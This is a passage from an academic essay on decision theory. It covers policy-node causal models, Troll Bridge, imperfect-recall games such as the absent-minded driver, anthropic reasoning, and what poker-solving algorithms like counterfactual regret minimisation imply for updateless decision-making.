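Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a philosophy thesis from Oxford, does this by adding a node for the agent's policy to the causal graph. Barnett scores an act a as

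EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) × U(o),

where Cr is the agent's degree of belief and π_a means being the kind of agent that does a in this problem. Arrows run from the policy node to both the act and the prediction. Setting the node to "take one box" therefore also fills the opaque box, and the agent takes one box.

The node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as its original source code or, in a person, a collection of neurons. The agent supposes that it runs a different function, which involves no contradiction, whereas an FDT agent supposes that the same function has a different output. Barnett intervenes on the policy instead of conditioning on it, because agents that pet kittens are still more likely to be infected, even though their policy doesn't cause the infection.

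This also gives Barnett an answer to Soares and Fallenstein, who argued that an agent ranking policies causally would pay in retro blackmail. The agent's original code produced both the blackmailer's copy and the agent's later behaviour, so an agent that intervenes on that code will refuse. This answer requires that the agent can treat code that already exists as something it is choosing. Barnett argues that anyone who chooses an act also chooses to have been the kind of agent that performs it. A defender of CDT can reply that the code is as much a part of the past as the contents of the box.

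In counterfactual mugging, the graph doesn't settle whether you should pay. The coin lands after the policy exists and before you act. You refuse if you set the coin to tails, as you have observed, and pay if you leave its probability at one half. Barnett needs a separate rule that agents shouldn't condition on anything they learn between the policy's creation and the act. Barnett sees no compelling argument for this rule in the mugging itself, and defends it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that case, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he can tell that you will reward him once you are home, when you no longer need him. A policy node thus provides scores without logical counterfactuals, but the agent can use them with or without updating.

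The scores also depend on how finely we divide the policies. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but you would get $100 off if you preregistered last year. You can't remember whether you did, and you think the probability that you did is p. If the policies are just "sign" and "don't sign", signing is worth 100p − 50 dollars, so you should sign if p is above one half. If "preregister and sign" is also a policy, it is the best one, and following it means signing whatever p is. Barnett says that if you are really uncertain about your past act, that act is not part of the policy you are choosing.

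Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent from it. Under this approach, the whiteboard is the policy node for both agents, so they cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the professor instead writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently produce the same algorithm, the agents share no policy node. Each then treats the other's choice as fixed and defects, although FDT would have both cooperate because they compute the same function.

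### Denying that there is anything to get right

Counterfactual nonrealists hold that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise. On this view, an agent needs only conditionals of the form "if I do this, that follows", which it works out while it is still unsure what it will do. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it can establish that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and that taking both brings $1,000, so it takes one.

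Counterfactual mugging is harder for nonrealists. If the coin lands heads, Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done on tails. A strict nonrealist can say that Omega carried out some calculation, but not that it reached the right answer. If the agent updates on tails, paying loses $100. If the agent instead uses material conditionals to choose a policy from the prior, it runs into the happy dance problem.

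These conditionals also allow spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem. Under one defence, known as the chicken rule, the agent performs any act that it proves it won't perform. If its proof system is sound, it never finds such a proof. But an agent that does whatever it can prove has the best result can still go wrong, as in a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10.

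1. Suppose the agent proves "if I cross, I get −10" and crosses anyway.
2. Its code lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing has a better result than staying. Since it does cross, these proofs contradict each other, and its proof system is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if the statement "if I cross, I get −10" has a proof, it is true. The agent's proof system can establish this, so by Löb's theorem the statement does have a proof.

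The agent doesn't cross, although its proof system is consistent and the bridge was safe. Adding the chicken rule doesn't help, because a troll can also punish agents that cross because of that rule. Barnett's kind of agent would cross if its graph had no arrow from its policy to the consistency of its proof system, but someone has to decide to leave out that arrow.

### Supposing that the code was different

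Under another alternative, policy-dependent source code, the agent still considers what would follow from a different choice, but it supposes that its code was different all along. An agent that in fact goes left evaluates going right by imagining a world in which it had code that goes right, and that world is logically consistent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who had read the other code would have made the other prediction, so the agent takes one box. If the agent is also updateless about observations, it pays in counterfactual mugging, because code that pays on tails would have earned the $10,000 on heads.

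The drawback is that the rest of the world has to change too. If the code was different, the programmers wrote something different, so something must have led them to do so, and so on back to different initial conditions or random events. Barnett's intervention cuts the arrows into the policy node and leaves the programmers' past unchanged.

Suppose an agent has found many times that going left brings $10 and going right brings $5. A world that produced an agent who goes right despite that experience might be unusual in other ways. If the agent thinks that in such a world going right has a 10% chance of paying $100 and a 90% chance of paying $5, going right scores 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50, so it goes right. It could make this mistake again and again. Whether an agent would reason like this depends on details that nobody has worked out.

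Defenders reply that it is stranger to imagine a perfect optimizer choosing the worse option than to imagine that the agent isn't a perfect optimizer. That may be true, but the less strange world can still be the wrong one for evaluating the choice. Like EDT, the approach treats a choice as evidence about the kind of process that made the agent, so it raises the same question about kittens. In Troll Bridge, the verdict depends on which different code the agent imagines. If that code has a special exception that says "cross here", the troll has a plausible reason to blow up the bridge.

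### What would settle the point

The two versions of the happy dance problem are a good test for any proposed method. The method should derive how the chance of money varies with the agent's policy from a description of how the money gets there, without being given the answer. A causal graph can do this when the predictor has a copy of the agent's code, if we have a way to decide where to put the policy node. With policy-dependent source code, we would also need a limit on how much of the world may change along with the code.

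Demski would reconsider if someone proved that material conditionals agree with other methods once we handle the agent's beliefs about itself properly. He conjectures that some further problem would appear instead.

The case of the two students who independently write the same program is a harder test, because people disagree about the right answer. If their agents should defect, causal models could in principle score every policy without logical counterfactuals. If they should cooperate, physical causes aren't enough. We would need either an account of how one computation bears on another, or agents that can learn from experience how the world responds to their policies. Researchers are attempting the second with infra-Bayesian agents.

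## What games with imperfect recall show

Sometimes an agent faces the same choice more than once and can't tell the occasions apart. It follows the same policy each time, so its choices are linked without any predictor. Game theorists can score its possible policies using only the rules of the game.

A game has imperfect recall if a player forgets something she knew earlier. Game theorists traditionally set such games aside. Piccione and Rubinstein returned to them in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), which studies games with a single player. They found that some details, such as when the player makes her decision, can change what she should do if she has imperfect recall but make no difference if her memory is perfect. The player could also be an organisation whose members share its interests but can't pass on what they know.

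### The absent-minded driver

In the absent-minded driver problem, a man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway. The second exit leads home, for a payoff of 4. The first leads to a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

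If the driver can't randomise, he should always continue, which has a payoff of 1, rather than always leave, which has a payoff of 0. He can do better by continuing at each exit with some probability p.

| Journey | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 1 − p | 0 |
| Leaves at the second exit | p × (1 − p) | 4 |
| Drives past both | p² | 1 |

The plan is worth V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². Its slope is 4 − 6p, so it peaks at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. To get this, he has to randomise at the exits. If he instead tosses a coin in the bar to choose between the two fixed plans, which are worth 0 and 1, he gets 1/2 on average, less than the 1 he gets by always continuing.

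### Reconsidering at an exit

Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3, sets off and comes to an exit. On an average journey he reaches the first exit once and the second exit 2/3 of a time, so Piccione and Rubinstein put the chance that he is at the first at 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He now reconsiders p, assuming that he will use the new value here and at any later exit. At the first exit, the new value is worth 4p − 3p², as before. At the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is therefore

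3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which peaks at p = 1/3. Continuing with probability 1/3 now seems to be worth 1.8, and keeping to the plan only 1.6.

The same thing happens if the driver can't randomise. He planned to continue every time, so he is equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving seems worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for continuing. But if he is someone who leaves at exits, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

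Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because the driver's preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit. One principle is that he should keep to the best plan unless his information or preferences change, but another is that he should maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs.

Schwarz (2015) points out in *Lost memories and useless coins* that the driver gets the figure of 1/3 by judging a new value of p while still using the old value to calculate his 3/5 chance of being at the first exit. If he uses the new value at both exits, that chance is 1 ÷ (1 + p), and his expected payoff is (8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p). This peaks at p ≈ 0.53, so the correction doesn't bring him back to 2/3.

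### Controlling one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit decides only what he does there, and should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he expects to continue at the other exit with probability 2/3, his options are worth:

- leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

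He is indifferent between leaving and continuing, so he has no reason to depart from his plan to continue with probability 2/3. No other probability would leave him indifferent, because if he expected to continue at the other exit more often than that, he would prefer to leave at this one, and if he expected to continue there less often, he would prefer to continue here.

Piccione and Rubinstein had described this approach themselves, but they didn't think it was the only reasonable one. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should believe that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. The approach also gives no answer if he can't randomise, because he should leave at this exit if he expects to continue at the other, and continue if he expects to leave there.

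Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two separate agents, either of whom might come first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that one agent could always leave while the other always continues, which the driver can't do because he has only one rule for both exits. The agents would get 4 when the one who continues comes first and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.

Wei Dai took up the example in 2009 and asked why experts hadn't settled on a simpler answer. The driver could remember his plan, or work it out again at the exit, and then follow it, as UDT does. In Dai's version, the world is a program that calls the agent at each exit with a random string as input. The agent finds that the average payoff is highest if it leaves on a third of the possible strings, and it can work this out without knowing how likely it is to be at the first exit. Dai guessed that this answer seemed too simple to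 publish, or too alien for people to accept.

Piccione and Rubinstein were close to Dai's view. They called committing to the best initial plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. But agreement about the driver gives updatelessness only limited support. The driver can justify following his plan on the principle that plans should stand until something changes. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can accept the same principle, because learning that the coin landed tails is a change.

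### Two ways to locate yourself

The dispute about the driver also involves how to form beliefs when you don't know where you are. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability of being at a given point is proportional to the number of times you expect to be there, which gives the driver a 3/5 chance of being at the first exit. The self-sampling assumption (SSA), in the form that matters here, takes the original probability of each complete history in which your situation occurs and divides it equally among the points in that history where you might be. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3 and sees both exits with probability 2/3, so under SSA the chance that he is at the first exit is 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 2/3.

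An example by Aumann, Hart and Perry shows why the odds at an exit can properly differ from the odds at the start. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a passenger has an even chance of being driven on at each exit and can't remember passing any. A lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits. One ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average, because the car passes both exits only a quarter of the time. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every exit gains $5 on average:

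1/2 × (−$30) + 1/4 × (−$60) + 1/4 × ($200 − $60) = $5.

He gains because he always holds two tickets when he wins. SIA accounts for this by giving him a one-third chance of winning whenever he is at an exit, so each ticket is worth $33.33.

However, SIA does not always lead to good decisions. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any other waking. At each waking, she may accept a bet that gains g dollars on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she always accepts, her average gain is 0.5 × g − 1 dollars, because on tails she loses twice.

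SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3 on waking, and SSA gives it 1/2. A CDT agent counts only the current bet, while an EDT agent assumes it makes the same choice at every waking. The four combinations value the bet as follows.

| Agent | g = $1.10 | g = $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average from always accepting | −$0.45 | +$0.50 |
| CDT with SIA | −$0.30 | +$0.33 |
| EDT with SSA | −$0.45 | +$0.50 |
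| CDT with SSA | +$0.05 | +$1.00 |
| EDT with SIA | −$0.97 | −$0.33 |

CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA accept the good bet and refuse the bad one. EDT with SIA counts the extra waking twice, once in its beliefs and once in the consequences of its choice, so it refuses a bet it should accept. CDT with SSA doesn't count the extra waking at all, so it accepts a bet that loses money. The driver who arrives at 0.53 uses EDT with SIA, and the driver in Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis uses CDT with SIA.

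### Why the best plan gives no reason to deviate

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a CDT agent with SIA beliefs never has a reason to depart from a plan that was best at the start. The driver's case shows why. Suppose he expects to continue with probability c. Aumann, Hart and Perry's reasoning implies that continuing at this exit is better than leaving by (4 − 6c) ÷ (1 + c), where the numerator is the slope of V at c and the denominator is the number of exits he expects to reach.

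This holds in general. An agent that changes its policy slightly changes what it does at every visit to the situation, and for a small change, the total effect is the sum of the effects of changing each visit alone. SIA weights the visits in the same way. So if the agent could gain by deviating at one visit, a small change to its policy would also have been an improvement, and the policy wasn't the best one.

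A plan that CDT with SIA permits is not always the best one. Suppose that leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If the driver continues at each exit with probability p, the plan's expected value is 1 − p + 2p². CDT with SIA permits three values of p, but only p = 1 is optimal.

| Probability of continuing | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
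| 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 2 |

A driver who always leaves is sure that he is at the first exit. If he continued, he would expect to leave at the next exit and get 0, so he leaves and gets 1. A driver who continues with probability p = 1/4 expects 0.8 whether he leaves or continues, so he has no reason to change, although this is the worst plan. Always continuing is the best plan, but a CDT agent that expects to leave can't reach that plan by changing one choice at a time.

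An EDT agent with SSA beliefs ranks the values of p exactly as the planner does, because it assumes that it will behave the same way at both exits, and so it continues every time. But this agent can go wrong when the player faces more than one kind of situation. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A player chooses L, C or R, and if she chooses L, she faces the same choice again without knowing that she has already made it. She then chooses X or Y. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, and R followed by Y pays 1. Everything else pays nothing.

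| Strategy | Average payoff | CDT with SIA | EDT with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | No reason to change | Would change |
| R, then Y | 1 | No reason to change | No reason to change |
| L or R with equal chance, then X | 1.25 | No reason to change | No reason to change |

In the second row, R and Y are each the best choice given the other, so she must change both at once to reach 1.25. EDT with SSA coordinates her choices only across situations she can't tell apart. Policy selection also coordinates them across situations she can tell apart, because it compares complete strategies.

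### How hard the best plan is to find

When a single player remembers everything, a computer can find her best strategy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the game. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall, finding the best strategy is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no such method. The problem remains NP-hard when the player has only one kind of situation to consider and no play lasts more than three moves, and also in somewhat larger games where she never meets the same situation twice in one play.

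The best strategy in a game with imperfect recall can be hard to find because the expected payoff is a polynomial in the player's probabilities, such as 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues show how to build a game for any polynomial, so a method that always found the best strategy could also find the highest point of any polynomial over those probabilities. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method can even get as close as we like to the best payoff.

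The strategies that satisfy CDT with SIA are easier to find. At these strategies, no small change in the probabilities raises the payoff to first order, so a program can search for one by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities to raise the payoff. Finding one precisely still seems to be hard in the worst case, though probably not NP-hard. Finding one that reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. Strategies that satisfy EDT with SSA probably can't be approximated efficiently either.

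Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this is a reason to prefer CDT with SIA for some purposes. It may be a good reason for someone designing an algorithm, but the algorithm can settle on a worse plan. In the variant with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a program that starts with a probability of continuing below 1/4 and adjusts it step by step to raise its expected payoff will end up always leaving, which yields 1, when always continuing would yield 2. The difficulty of finding the best plan also matters to an updateless agent, which has to do this calculation or accept a worse plan.

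### Supposing that you are the prediction

In the cases so far, a single player has made all the linked choices using one rule. The same framework covers a predictor that runs a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation should take one box. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and if it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. The expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

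*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this idea extends. It can handle a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, because we can model her as tossing a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. By SIA, the agent is equally likely to be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. It therefore has a one-third chance of being the simulation, so taking one box rather than two gains an expected 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

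Other kinds of dependence need more simulations. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does. Theodora wakes twice without remembering the other waking, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

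F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − 4/3 × p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times at each waking, then did what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore suppose that she is one of six simulations or the real Dorothea, each with probability 1/7. A CDT agent with these beliefs is content to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. These plans are worth about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. The last is the best possible plan, and the middle one is the worst.

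Cooper and colleagues then drop the simulations. Their agent supposes that it could be any part of the world that depends on its policy, and gives more weight to parts that respond more strongly to small changes in that policy. They call this generalised generalised thirding, after the answer of 1/3 to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. If the dependence is smooth, meaning that its slope is defined everywhere, the best policy is always one that a CDT agent with these beliefs would keep to.

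Suppose a predictor reads the agent's policy and fills the opaque box if the probability of taking one box is at least one half. The best policy is to take one box with probability exactly one half, which yields $1,000,500 on average. A CDT agent will randomise only if both acts look equally good, so its beliefs about whether it is the real agent or the prediction must balance the $1,000 it would lose by taking one box as the real agent against what it would gain as the prediction. If the transparent box holds $2,000 instead, the best policy is still one half, but the same beliefs no longer balance the two. Cooper and colleagues don't let beliefs depend on the payoffs, so no single account of what to believe works for both versions.

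A stronger theorem shows that, in one problem with a sudden jump, the best plan fails for every theory of self-location that meets two mild conditions. The conditions are that the agent takes seriously that it might be an exact copy of itself, if there may be one, and that it doesn't believe it is somewhere it could never be.

### What these games leave out

We can put counterfactual mugging into the same form. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates you, tells the simulation that the coin landed tails and asks it for $100. When you are asked for money, you are equally likely to be the real person after tails or the simulation after heads. CDT with SIA therefore recommends paying even after you update on being asked, because paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, the same as its value by the prior.

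This gives a fairly ordinary reason to follow the updateless plan, but only if the simulation cares about the money that the real person receives. That condition holds in the games because the player has one payoff for each complete history. It fails for the selfish person in the Bomb case, who cares only about whichever copy she is. If she is the simulation, her choice doesn't affect her own fate, so the possibility that she is the simulation gives her no reason to take the left-hand box.

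The argument also requires you to believe that you might be the simulation. If Omega makes its prediction by studying your code without running it, there is no simulation for you to be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, because anything certain to act as you do deserves to count as a copy. Someone who already doubts that she should pay Omega may find this harder to accept than updatelessness itself. Cooper and colleagues also say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. They take the best plan as the standard and ask which beliefs would lead a CDT agent to it, so their results can't show a sceptic that the standard is right.

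They also take the dependence as given. F(p) is part of the description of Dorothea's problem, and the theory of imperfect recall gives an agent no way to work it out unless the predictor runs an exact copy of that agent.

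## What poker programs show about choosing whole strategies

In Dorothea's problem, someone had to specify how her twin would respond to each policy. A poker player can work out her opponent's response by assuming that he will try to win as much of her money as he can. With that assumption and the rules of the game, she can score any strategy. Programs that work this way have beaten top human players. Defenders of updatelessness have appealed to poker. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, for example, argues that an agent may do well to act the same way whether or not it knows a secret, and adds that poker "is all about this phenomenon".

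### Bluffing with one queen in three

Suppose the pot holds $2 and there is one bet left to make. The first player holds an ace or a queen with equal chance, and her opponent holds a king. He knows all this but can't see her card. She can check, in which case the player with the higher card wins the pot, or bet $1. If she bets, he can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding $1 of his own, and then the player with the higher card wins it all.

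With an ace, she should always bet. Checking wins her $2, while betting wins $2 if he folds and $3 if he calls. With a queen, checking wins nothing, and betting wins $2 if he folds and loses $1 if he calls. So whether to bluff with a queen depends on how often he calls, which depends on how often her bets come from aces.

Let b be the probability that she bets when she has a queen. If he calls, he loses $1 to an ace and wins $3 from a queen, so he should call if b is above one third and fold if it is below. She averages 1 + b dollars if he folds to every bet and 1.5 − b/2 dollars if he calls every bet.

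| How often she bets a queen | He always folds | He always calls | He responds as well as he can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| One time in three | $1.33 | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| Always | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

She can't find the one-third figure by thinking about the queen alone. Language models seem to make the mistake of considering one hand at a time. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested several of them at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. GPT-5.3 re-raised an opening bet only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others, so a clever opponent could tell when it was strong. Provost and colleagues think the models look for the best play with each hand separately.

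### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Real poker has too many strategies for a program to compare them one by one. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program plays against itself many times and learns from its regrets. Its regret for an action is how much better it would have done by always taking that action in a given situation. The method works as follows:

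1. Each player starts by choosing every action with equal probability at every information set.
2. The program holds the opponent's current strategy fixed and works out the counterfactual value of each action. This is what the player would get on average if she had played to reach that information set, took the action there and then followed her current strategy.
3. It subtracts the value of her current strategy at that information set and multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would let her get there. It adds the result to a running total for the action.
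4. In the next round, she chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, she chooses evenly.
5. After many rounds, the program returns each player's average strategy, not the last one.

In the small game, both players start by mixing evenly. When the bettor has a queen, bluffing is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 and checking is worth $0, so her even mixture is worth $0.25. Betting would have done $0.25 better and checking $0.25 worse. She gets a queen half the time, so the running totals are +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for checking. Only betting has a positive total, so in round two she always bluffs with a queen. Her opponent has learned to call every bet, so each bluff loses $1. The total for checking rises by 0.5 to 0.375, and the total for betting stays at 0.125. In round three she bluffs with probability 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.375), or one quarter.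 The strategies keep fluctuating, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which she bluffs with one queen in three and he calls two bets in three.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for her whole strategy is at most the sum of her positive regrets at the individual information sets. Their bound on her average regret halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's average regret exceeds ε and both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy.

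The word "counterfactual" refers to step 2. Suppose the small game had a second round of betting, and the player currently never bets a queen in the first. She would never reach the second round having bet a queen, so if the program weighted that situation by its actual probability, it would learn nothing about it. The program therefore leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the situation and uses only the probabilities of chance and the opponent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the reason CFR keeps learning about situations that rarely arise.

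Unlike a logical counterfactual, this supposes only that a player makes a different move, which the rules allow, while her opponent's strategy stays the same. If the opponent were a predictor who had read her program, holding his strategy fixed would be a mistake, the same one that leads causal decision theory to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Solving part of a game

A chess player can find the best move from the position on the board, without knowing how the game reached it. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to explain why a poker player can't do the same. Player 1 sees how a fair coin landed and player 2 doesn't. She can sell the coin or keep it and let him guess how it landed. Selling is worth $0.50 to her if the coin landed heads and −$0.50 if it landed tails. If she keeps it, she loses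 $1 if he guesses correctly and wins $1 if he doesn't.

His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Keeping the coin is then worth $0.50 to her on heads and −$0.50 on tails, the same as selling it, so her average winnings are zero. But if the coin sells for $0.50 on tails and −$0.50 on heads, he should guess heads three quarters of the time. His best strategy depends on the sale prices even though the guessing game is the same in both cases and he knows, by the time he guesses, that she didn't sell.

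Poker programs usually start with a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game found by solving a simplified version. During play, they solve the part they have reached in more detail. Suppose the blueprint for Coin Toss has player 1 keep the coin three quarters of the time when it lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. It has player 2 guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and forfeit $1 the rest of the time.

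Brown and Sandholm call it unsafe to improve his strategy in the obvious way, by updating on the blueprint. If she follows the blueprint and keeps the coin, the chance of heads is 0.6, so updating would have him always guess heads. She could then take advantage of him by keeping the coin only on tails.

| Player 2's strategy | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Most that player 1 can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
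| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin solving | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | $0.375 |
| Best strategy | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | $0 |

Safe methods don't assume that player 1 followed the blueprint. One such method, resolving, solves a modified game in which she can skip the guessing game and take what she could have won there against the blueprint, which is $0 on heads and $0.50 on tails. If player 2 always guessed heads, she would enter on tails and win $1, so the solution has to limit her to $0.50 on tails. His new strategy is then no more exploitable than the blueprint, meaning that an opponent who knew it could win no more from him. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still defines safety this way.

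Resolving may not improve on the blueprint, because the blueprint, including its forfeits, is one of the solutions. Maxmargin solving maximizes the smallest reduction in player 1's winnings across the ways her coin could have landed. Brown and Sandholm's method also accounts for what she gave up by not selling the coin. She won't keep a coin that landed heads if she can do better by selling it, so player 2 can safely guess heads less often.

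If the program could pay her for declining exactly what she would get against his best strategy, $0.50 on heads and −$0.50 on tails, it would find that strategy. It has to estimate those amounts, and bad estimates can leave it worse off than the blueprint. But a simplified game can produce good estimates even when its strategies are poor. In one test, a simplified game 0.02% of the size of the full game produced a first-player strategy that would lose 112 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of each hand) per hand to a perfect opponent. But its estimate of the second player's winnings under perfect play was 35 thousandths, close to the true figure of 37.

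Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in a reduced form of Texas hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The blueprints sorted almost 1.3 million situations into either 200 or 30,000 groups.

| Method | 200 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| No subgame solving | 283.7 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 19.5 |
| Their method with estimated values | 49.3 | 9.8 |

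Unsafe solving did surprisingly well in most of the tests, but with the finer blueprint it produced a strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the unchanged blueprint.

The same techniques let a program respond to a bet that its blueprint doesn't include. Earlier programs treated a bet of $101 as $100, whereas nested solving computes a new strategy for the actual bet. Burch (2017) describes a further step called continual re-solving. As the program plays, it solves the next part of the game again and estimates the value of play beyond that part. DeepStack used this method to beat a group of 33 professional players.

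### How strong the programs are

Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified form of two-player limit hold'em with about 1.65 × 10^12 states, roughly a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. After two billion rounds, which took less than two weeks on four processors, a perfect opponent within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. Two of Zinkevich's co-authors, Michael Bowling and Michael Johanson, essentially solved the full limit game in 2015 with two other researchers. No-limit hold'em is far larger, with about 10^161 decision points. Brown and Sandholm's Libratus was the first program to beat top human players at its two-player form. Li, Wang and Huang (2026) report in *PokerSkill* that this took more than 15 million core-hours of computation.

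The poker training company GTO Wizard has a program that works out its strategy during play. Provost and colleagues, who work there, report that it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 194 ± 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 150,000 hands. They say strong professionals win about 50. GPT-5.3, the best language model they tested, lost to the program by 160 ± 30 without special help. Li and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 detailed rules written by experienced players, including how often to play each starting hand, and cut its loss from 132 ± 25 to 57 ± 21.

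These scores are weak evidence of how well the models balance their bluffs. Provost and colleagues point out that their program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it punishes bad moves but not good moves made too often or too rarely. In the small game, if the opponent always calls two bets in three, the first player averages $1.33 whether she never bluffs or always does. Bluffing at the wrong rate can lower her average only if the opponent adapts to her.

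### Whether poker supports updatelessness

Poker programs show that a player should plan her play for all her possible hands together. But an agent that updates can carry out the resulting strategy without regret. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the opponent's strategy, so if the player forgets nothing, it prescribes a best act in every situation she can actually reach. If the opponent calls two bets in three, a bluff with a queen is worth 1/3 × $2 − 2/3 × $1 = $0, the same as checking. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, someone who has seen tails expects to lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing.

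A version of the small game comes closer to the mugging. In it, the opponent reads the first player's strategy before the deal and folds whenever he is indifferent. If she plans to bluff with one queen in three, he folds to every bet. When she holds a queen, she knows he will fold and would gain $2 by betting, but her plan is to check two times in three. If she could bind herself to this plan, she would average $1.33. She gets the same average at equilibrium, where she gains nothing by departing from her plan. Von Stengel and Zamir's work implies that the commitment and equilibrium payoffs are equal in every two-player zero-sum game.

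Alice's card game looks like poker but isn't zero-sum, because Bob is rewarded for an accurate estimate and not for Alice's losses. Alice does better if she can bind herself to hide her low cards, so her game is better evidence for updatelessness than poker is. Someone who updates can reply, though, that Alice needs a way to bind herself.

Unsafe solving updates on the blueprint and then picks the best reply, which goes wrong because player 1 may not have followed the blueprint. If she had, always guessing heads would be right. Player 2 needs to allow for her changing her strategy, and he can do this without ignoring anything he has learned, so the failure doesn't count against updating.

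At equilibrium, the player with a queen is indifferent between betting and checking, so her updated beliefs don't determine how often she should bluff. She gets the figure of one time in three by considering how her opponent would respond to her whole strategy. This is a good reason to plan in whole strategies, though CFR doesn't compare them. It improves play at each information set separately, which is enough to approximate an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.

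The usual game tree can't represent counterfactual mugging as Nesov described it. Payoffs in the tree depend only on the moves players make, but in Nesov's problem the payoff on heads depends on what you would have done on tails, which is not a move anyone made.

### More than two players

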